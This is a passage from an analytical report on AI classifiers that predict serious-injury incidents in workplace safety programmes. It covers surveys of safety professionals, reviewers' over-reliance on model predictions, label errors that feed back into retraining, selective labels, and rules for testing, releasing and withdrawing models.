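Surveys of safety professionals are easier to find than tests on them. Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software under the name Enablon, and the National Safety Council commissioned a survey on environment, health and safety (EHS), *EHS Readiness in 2026* (2026). The National Safety Council (2026) reports that 1,053 people in safety, operations and risk-management roles in US industries took part early in the year. Twenty per cent described extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, and another 62% moderate or limited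 use. Ninety per cent had some concern about AI, and 65% named over-reliance as a key risk.

The middle group's level of AI use is less clear. Risk & Insurance's *AI Adoption in EHS Has Moved Beyond Experimentation* (2026) describes the same 82% as making "at least moderate" use and puts non-users at 2%. That would leave 16% for another answer, such as limited use, so the trade magazine's version may be correct. Neither version gives the number of these organisations that use AI to predict PSIF, rather than to draft reports or answer questions about procedures.

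Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the results, since a headline that most of the profession already uses AI may encourage the rest to buy it. The 65% figure looks less suspicious because worries about over-reliance don't obviously help sell software, although a vendor can also advertise human oversight as a product feature. The National Safety Council's involvement makes outright distortion less likely, but the results are still based on opinions rather than measurements.

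Even a fully independent survey couldn't show how often reviewers accept wrong predictions. Respondents may name over-reliance as a risk because they have seen it in colleagues, read about it, or found it on a list of options. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had just spent 20 hours learning about AI's limitations, so they had presumably heard of over-reliance, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

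Attitudes have some relevance, since they were linked to over-reliance in the experiment with emissions tables. But that experiment also measured behaviour, while the safety survey measured only attitudes.

Another vendor's survey found more confidence in AI, with 70% of 1,008 safety professionals saying they trust AI-generated insights to inform their decisions (VelocityEHS, 2026). The two results can both be true. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 35% would have expressed both trust and concern, and someone can consistently trust a tool while worrying that others trust it too much. A reviewer may also trust AI for one task and distrust it for another, which answers to a single general question wouldn't show.

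Evotix, which sells safety software, and What Works Institute surveyed 135 safety leaders in North America and Europe for *Risk Recalibrated*. The share of respondents' organisations using predictive analytics for serious-injury risk had risen from 24% to 49% in a year, and 59% of respondents said their organisations use AI output for safety decisions. Among that 59%, 97% said a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but only 44% said reviewers have explicit authority to disagree with the AI and document the disagreement.

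The second group contains only about 80 people, so the 44% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The figure also reflects formal rules as leaders see them, and some reviewers may overrule the AI without written permission. Still, if reviewers can't record a disagreement, the log will contain only acceptances, even if they noticed every wrong prediction.

### Warnings from practitioners

Practitioners have also written about risks that these surveys didn't measure. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026) argues that AI may help an organisation prevent common injuries while weakening its ability to notice, contain and learn from unexpected problems. The article gives the example of a camera system that detects missing protective equipment. If the system is right 95% of the time, supervisors stop looking for themselves and lose the practice they would need in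 an unusual case.

The argument is plausible but not supported by data. PSIF review could produce the same loss of practice if reviewers saw only reports that a model had already flagged. They would get plenty of practice at rejecting false flags but little at finding danger in narratives that look ordinary. The article recommends that people keep practising such observation even when the system is reliable, and randomly reviewing unflagged reports would also provide some of that practice.

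Second, the article warns that AI trained on general injury data may overlook the precursors of fatal events. A PSIF classifier is supposed to solve this problem, but it can have the same flaw if its training labels over-represent one kind of event, such as chemical releases. A third concern is that AI-written summaries make reports sound alike, so a reviewer may miss a useful clue, such as the local word for a cargo container.

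Hospital leaders who review safety events have expressed similar doubts. Tennermann and Rakover, writing for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), summarise discussions in an international network of chief quality officers. Some officers expect AI to find patterns sooner across large numbers of events. Others fear that it will oversimplify complicated events, particularly when the original report leaves out how people, equipment and procedures interacted. Tennermann and Rakover also list the risk that AI analysis will replace discussion among people who know the system better than the AI does.

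They also note that there is little real-world evidence of the benefits or the harms, so this too is informed opinion, but it is useful for deciding what to test. For example, an employer could compare the reasons reviewers write down before and after it installs a model, to see whether reviewers still mention local conditions that the model's explanation omits.

### How incident review differs from the doctors' tests

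The physicians had about 12 and a half minutes per case, probably more than many incident reviewers get. The Queensland coders spent a median of 37 seconds per record. Respondents to the *Risk Recalibrated* survey named staffing constraints and administrative demands among the things that make safety work harder, and an employer may have bought the model to save time. Unlike either group of doctors in the tests, a reviewer can phone the site to ask how far the wrench fell, but only if there is time to make the call.

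The radiologists' average reading time fell during the experiment. They may have been getting used to the screen, or they may have been checking the suggestions less carefully.

Incident review also differs from much ordinary work in the feedback reviewers get. If a reviewer confirms a false flag, the investigation may reveal the mistake within days. If the reviewer accepts a wrong "not PSIF", usually nothing happens, and no one learns of the error unless a similar incident injures someone. Reviewers may therefore learn to distrust certain kinds of flag without ever finding out which kinds of event the model misses.

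Most experiments on AI advice haven't given people feedback either. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which some participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

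Studies that gave people feedback had somewhat better results. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the two together had a g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without. When the AI also explained its answers, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The intervals for both feedback estimates include zero, and no study assigned feedback at random, so other features of the studies could explain the difference. But it makes sense that people can use explanations better once they have learned which ones accompany wrong answers.

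A safety department can create feedback that the work doesn't provide by having a panel label a random sample of past reports, then showing each reviewer the panel's answers and reasons for the reports that reviewer had decided. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback helps less, so the panel would have to work quickly and leave out reports on which its members disagree.

Wrong advice was also common in the doctors' tests. It made up 30% of the suggestions in the radiologists' main set and half of those given to the physicians who received errors. A queue of flagged reports can have a similar error rate, since about half of the VelocityEHS classifier's flags were wrong by the test labels. Errors are much rarer among unflagged reports. In the earlier collection, one unflagged report in 200 was a missed PSIF, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,400 of them to see as many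 errors as a radiologist saw in 40 mammograms. The doctors' results are therefore a better guide to errors of commission than to errors of omission. Reviewers who rarely see a missed PSIF may well catch a smaller share of them than the doctors' results suggest.

Finally, the physicians in the trial diagnosed invented patients, and nobody's budget or reputation depended on the answer. A reviewer of incident reports, by contrast, may prefer one answer. A supervisor who accepts that the dropped wrench was a PSIF may face an investigation of their own site and questions from senior managers. A safety manager who wants money for nets may prefer the higher rating. When definitions leave room for judgement, either can honestly reach the answer they prefer.

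A stake like this can look like automation bias in the log. A supervisor who accepts a wrong "not PSIF" might have reached the same verdict without the model, but can now cite the program's agreement. The same supervisor might reject a correct flag, which would look like algorithm aversion. If supervisors accept nearly every "not PSIF" and dispute many of the flags on their own sites, but treat both kinds of prediction alike on reports from elsewhere, their stake is a more likely explanation than their attitude to AI. An employer could check this by having reviewers from two sites judge a sample of each other's reports, with both groups given the same predictions and the same information about local conditions.

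## How reviewers' decisions shape the retrained model

A supervisor who accepts a wrong "not PSIF" prediction misclassifies one event. If the employer then trains the next model on that decision, the model can repeat the mistake on similar reports from other sites.

Employers have good reason to retrain, because workplaces change. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that clinical models can get much worse as their training data become stale, but also that updating them can introduce new risks. For incident reports, retraining is a cycle:

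1. The model predicts whether each new report describes a PSIF.
2. Reviewers accept or reject some of the predictions.
3. The software stores each decision as a label.
4. The developer refits the model on the old and new labels.
5. Someone tests the new version.
6. The employer releases it, and reviewers start seeing its predictions.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which the training or validation data depend on decisions people made using earlier predictions. The loop can therefore distort the test in step 5 as well as the model.

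*Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a classifier that labels comments about SAP software. Two people continuously correct its labels, and the developers retrain it in batches on a collection that has grown to 8,757 comments. The coders have to see a label to correct it, so any wrong label they leave uncorrected can end up in the training data for the next version.

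### Errors that survive review

Three rates determine how many stored labels are wrong. Let e be the model's error rate on the reviewed reports, a the share of its wrong predictions that reviewers accept, and o the share of its right predictions that they overturn. Then

label error = e × a + (1 − e) × o.

In the earlier collection of 10,000 reports, the model flagged 400, of which 200 were PSIF. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of the false flags and reject 5% of the true ones. The 30% rate is within the range that the Queensland trial found for accepting wrong suggestions.

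| | Confirmed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSIF | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not PSIF | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 400 |

The label error rate is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%, or 70 wrong labels, compared with 200 without review. But 60 of the 250 confirmed reports (24%) are not PSIF. An employer that treats the reviewers' decisions as correct will calculate a precision of 62.5%, when the true figure is 50%. The 60 wrongly confirmed reports also raise the estimate of recall, from 81% to 84% if the model missed 48 PSIF reports.

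Review can make labels worse. The model is wrong on only about 0.5% of unflagged reports. If reviewers accepted 30% of those wrong predictions and overturned 1% of the right ones, 1.1% of the labels would be wrong, more than twice the model's own error rate. A second blind reading of each report that a reviewer thinks the model should have flagged would catch many of the wrongly overturned predictions before retraining.

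### What the next model learns

The effect of the 60 wrong confirmations depends on whether the reports have something in common. Suppose all 60 describe tools that slid off low shelves, and the reviewers rejected every other kind of false flag. A retrained model that learned this pattern perfectly would flag 250 reports in a similar batch, made up of 190 with PSIF and 60 about tools sliding off low shelves. True precision would rise from 50% to 76%. If the reviewers decided as before, they would confirm every flag, and the dashboard would show precision of 100%.

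The retrained model is better in this case, but by less than the dashboard shows. The model's remaining false flags are the ones that reviewers don't catch, so another round of review wouldn't remove them. The model has also stopped flagging the 10 PSIF incidents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

If the wrong confirmations are random instead, the model has no such pattern to learn. About 30% of the reports that resemble false flags would be labeled positive, so a well-calibrated model would score these reports at about 0.30. Many would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.3.

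In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this process with 31,000 hospital records. Every year they retrained a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. They mostly studied the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a positive label (*a* = 100% for false flags). The model got worse over the years, although such a model can seem stable or even improved when judged by the labels it has corrupted.

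The choice of threshold affected how fast the model deteriorated. The threshold with the best initial F1 score produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who survived. A stricter threshold, with false alarms for 9%, performed better in the long run. VelocityEHS's researchers had good safety reasons for choosing a measure that tolerates false flags, but each extra false flag gives a reviewer another chance to add a wrong label to the training data.

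Human correction helped the model more than the drop in errors alone would suggest. When the simulation corrected half the false alarms at random, the model deteriorated less than when a stricter threshold halved their number. A stricter threshold removes only the lowest-scoring false alarms, whereas random correction also removes some high-scoring ones. Real reviewers may not do as well as the simulation, because they probably catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones.

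Software is unlikely to find the corrupted labels afterwards. On one of the data sets, none of the automatic methods that Adam and colleagues tested detected them better than chance. The wrong labels match the model's own predictions, so they don't stand out. The most effective remedy on the hospital records was to discard every case the model had predicted to be positive. A safety department that did this would lose the 190 correctly confirmed PSIF along with the 60 mistakes, a serious loss when PSIF are so rare.

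One round of retraining may do little damage. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a Toronto hospital's system for predicting which patients will deteriorate. They estimated that each retraining lowered AUC, the ranking measure used for the radiotherapy models, by less than 2%, but the losses added up. In the hospital, a correct alert could lead to treatment that prevented the predicted outcome, which made the alert look wrong. Incident review works differently because the incident has already happened, so a flag can change only what people record about it, not whether it was a PSIF.

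### Reports that nobody reads

Retraining on reviewed flags is also a problem because the other 9,600 reports have no reviewer's label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, explains that labels are "selective" when an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. In medicine, the related problem of verification bias arises when only selected patients get the test that would settle their diagnosis. Selective labels can bias both a model's training and estimates of its performance.

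*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, there is no repayment to observe. Unread incident reports are the easier case, because an expert can still read and label them.

An employer could leave the unread reports out of the training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example of the problem, in which a model accepts only one kind of case and all the accepted cases turn out to be positive. Refitting on those cases pushes the model's weight to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no negative cases to limit it. If a PSIF model were trained only on the 400 reviewed flags, its training data would have 250 positive labels and 150 negative ones, although PSIF make up only about 2.5% of the full collection. The data would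 include none of the ordinary harmless reports that the old model correctly left unflagged.

The usual alternative is to count unread reports as negatives, as VelocityEHS did for records with no expert label or ticked box. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), which examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, criticises a similar habit in biomedical research. When a decision prevented researchers from observing an outcome, they often assume the decision was correct and fill in the missing label accordingly. A model trained on those labels can reproduce the mistakes in the original decisions.

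Storing the 9,600 unflagged reports as negatives would create only 48 wrong labels, an error rate of 0.5%. But those 48 are almost a fifth of all the PSIF in the collection, and they may be concentrated in a few kinds of event. Suppose 35 reports describe tools that fell from scaffolds close to people, and all 35 are PSIF. The model flags five, which reviewers confirm, and the software stores the other 30 as negatives.

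Only 14% of these reports now have a positive label, so a model that learned this share would score similar reports at about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.3, it would flag none of them. If another 35 such reports arrived the next year, they would all be labeled negative and the positive share would fall to 7%, so retraining on the added data would make the model underestimate these reports even more.

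### Choosing reports for retraining

Experts can label flagged reports, reports on which the model had low confidence, or a random sample of reports. The table uses the rates from the earlier examples and assumes the experts label correctly.

| Reports that experts read | PSIF per 100 read | Errors they can correct | Errors they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | False flags | All missed PSIF |
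| Just below the threshold | 3 | Misses that the model nearly flagged | Misses with low scores |
| Random unflagged | Fewer than 1 | Any kind of miss, if the sample is large enough | False flags, and rare misses absent from the sample |

The Canadian hospital programme's software can send low-confidence cases to people before retraining. But if a report is hard because it lacks important facts, an expert's guess won't improve the model much.

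Labels from randomly sampled reports can have little effect on the retrained model. If experts read 600 of the 9,600 unflagged reports, they can expect to find about two of the 30 missed scaffold reports. If the other 28 stay in the training data as negatives, the positive share for this kind of event rises only from 14% to 20%, still below the threshold. It is better to remove the unread reports from the training data and count each of the 600 sampled ones 16 times, as in the recall estimate, although any mistake in labeling them then also counts 16 times.

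A missed PSIF can also help experts find others. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a computer-vision system whose developers sometimes use a reviewed mistake to search for related images. A safety department that discovers one missed scaffold report could search its collection for "scaffold" and "dropped", then have experts read every match. This may correct the model faster than waiting for random sampling to find more examples. Reports found this way shouldn't count 16 times, because they weren't randomly sampled.

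The department also has to decide whether two people should label each training report. *Automatic Coding of Open-ended Questions into Multiple Classes* (He and Schonlau, 2020) tested this by adding coding errors to survey answers with known codes. If two sets of codes already existed, having an expert settle the disagreements gave the most accurate classifier. With a fixed budget, coding more answers once was better than coding fewer answers twice, unless the error rate exceeded about 35% to 45%.

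The 17.5% label error in the worked case seems to favour single reading, but He and Schonlau simulated errors that didn't depend on a model's predictions, whereas reviewers who over-rely on a model repeat its mistakes. The threshold could also differ for a label with only two values. A reasonable compromise would be to have one person read most training reports without seeing the prediction, and save double readings for the test set. A second reader who also sees the prediction adds little assurance, because showing several people the same suggestions makes them agree more, as Schroeder and colleagues note.

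### New hazards and new definitions

The data in the US injury survey changed suddenly in 2020. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of respiratory illness rose from 1.1 to 44.0 cases per 10,000 full-time workers in one year. The National Safety Council reports that the category that included COVID-19 had 390,020 cases with days away from work, after having none since 2016. The autocoder could therefore learn almost nothing about these cases from its earlier training data.

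The Bureau of Labor Statistics had people code every 2020 case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", and later added COVID-19 cases to the autocoder's training data. The Bureau reports that the share of nature-of-injury codes assigned automatically fell from 94% in 2019 to 73% in 2020, then recovered to 95% in 2021. Manual coding gave the Bureau training labels that didn't depend on a model trained without COVID-19 cases.

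A safety department could use the same rule when a site introduces a new hazard, such as large lithium batteries. Experts would label every report that mentions the batteries until the model had enough examples. A keyword rule misses reports that use other words, and it works only if someone knows to look for the new hazard. Random review can find hazards that nobody has anticipated.

In 2023 the Bureau began using a new version of its injury classification, with different codes for the same events. It had used the previous version for 2011 to 2022, and the change caused a break in its statistical series. The Bureau also had to convert its old training data to the new codes. Some old codes can simply be replaced with new ones, but if an old code has been split into two, its name alone isn't enough to determine which new code a case needs.

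PSIF labels are especially hard to convert to new rules because they have only two values. If an employer adopts the Edison Electric Institute's rules, the wrench that fell twelve metres changes from PSIF to "low-severity", but other old PSIF labels stay the same, so the old label alone isn't enough to determine the new one. If reviewers had recorded the object's weight, the height, the worker's distance and any direct controls, software could apply the new rules to many old reports. Without those facts, someone would have to reread the reports. The department would also need to relabel its test set, and it couldn't treat a lower PSIF count after the change as evidence of safer work.

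### Keeping the test independent

A department needs a random test set that experts have labelled without seeing the model's predictions. It should draw these reports before anyone reads them and never use them for training. *WeVisOne-VL* describes a fixed monitoring set that the developers also keep out of threshold setting. This is useful because if they chose the best of 20 thresholds on the test set, its score would be partly due to luck. Reports of the same event should all go into the training set or all go into the test set, since near-copies in both would make the test too easy.

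Holding back some of the reviewers' ordinary decisions wouldn't be enough to test the retrained model, because the test would favour a model that copied every reviewer's mistake over one that was always right. On the 400 reviewed flags, the first would match all of the stored labels and the second only 82.5% of them.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* shows that the measured benefit of AI assistance can depend heavily on which labels are used to judge it. Against the original labels, which came from the same repository as the AI's training labels, people's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with assistance. Against an independent panel's labels for the clear images, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Most of the gain under the original labels came from images that the panel found ambiguous. The panel's members often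 disagreed, so its labels were not certainly better, but they were produced without the AI.

For training labels, a department can allow reviewers to see predictions if it records that they did. Each stored label should include:

- whether the prediction was visible, and which model version produced it
- the reviewer's first judgement, if there was one, and the final decision
- why the report was selected for review
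- the PSIF definition in force

The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* similarly emphasises tracking the people a model's predictions affect. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions immediately before and after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of cases. They also suggest leaving out cases with unreliable predictions when updating the model. With such records, a safety department could also train one version on blind labels only and another on all labels, then compare the two on the blind test set.

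A disagreement between a model and an existing label should prompt a review, not an automatic correction. *WeVisOne-VL* changes a label only after someone has found a fault in it. Otherwise, a confident but mistaken model could overwrite the correct labels that would reveal its errors.

### Releasing and withdrawing a model

The department should run the old and new models on the same test reports. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that an update meant to improve a model can introduce new errors, which overall scores may hide. Suppose the test set contains 50 PSIF reports, of which the old model finds 40 and the new one 42. The new model could have missed five of the old model's 40 and still reached 42 by finding seven others.

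Those counts are too close to show that either model is better, but someone can read the five lost reports. If they all describe falls from height, the department should not release the new model until it has investigated. Reviewers may have learned to trust the old model on falls, and nobody would have told them that the new one was worse.

A gradual release limits the damage from mistakes the test didn't reveal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, initially used its autocoder only for review. An employer could first run a new PSIF model without showing anyone its predictions. This would test its accuracy on current reports, but, as Adam and colleagues point out, a silent trial can't show how a model will affect future labels. The department needs to keep some reviews blind after release to measure that effect.

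The department should set the conditions for withdrawing the model before release, when nobody yet has to defend its performance. Those conditions should be based on blind random reviews, because reviewers' over-reliance on the model can inflate the dashboard figures. Suppose experts read 200 random unflagged reports a month and normally find about one PSIF. A rule to suspend the model after four or more in a month would cause a false alarm about once in four years. If the rate of misses quadrupled, the rule would have a 57% chance of detecting the change in the first month and 81% within two. A single missed event could also justify suspension if it showed that the model no longer recognised a whole class of fatal hazards.

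The department also needs a usable replacement for a withdrawn model, such as the previous version or enough experts to read the reports themselves. After the withdrawal, it should set aside the labels reviewers made while they could see the model's predictions. Experts can then relabel a random sample of those reports blind to check whether the remaining labels are fit for training the next version.
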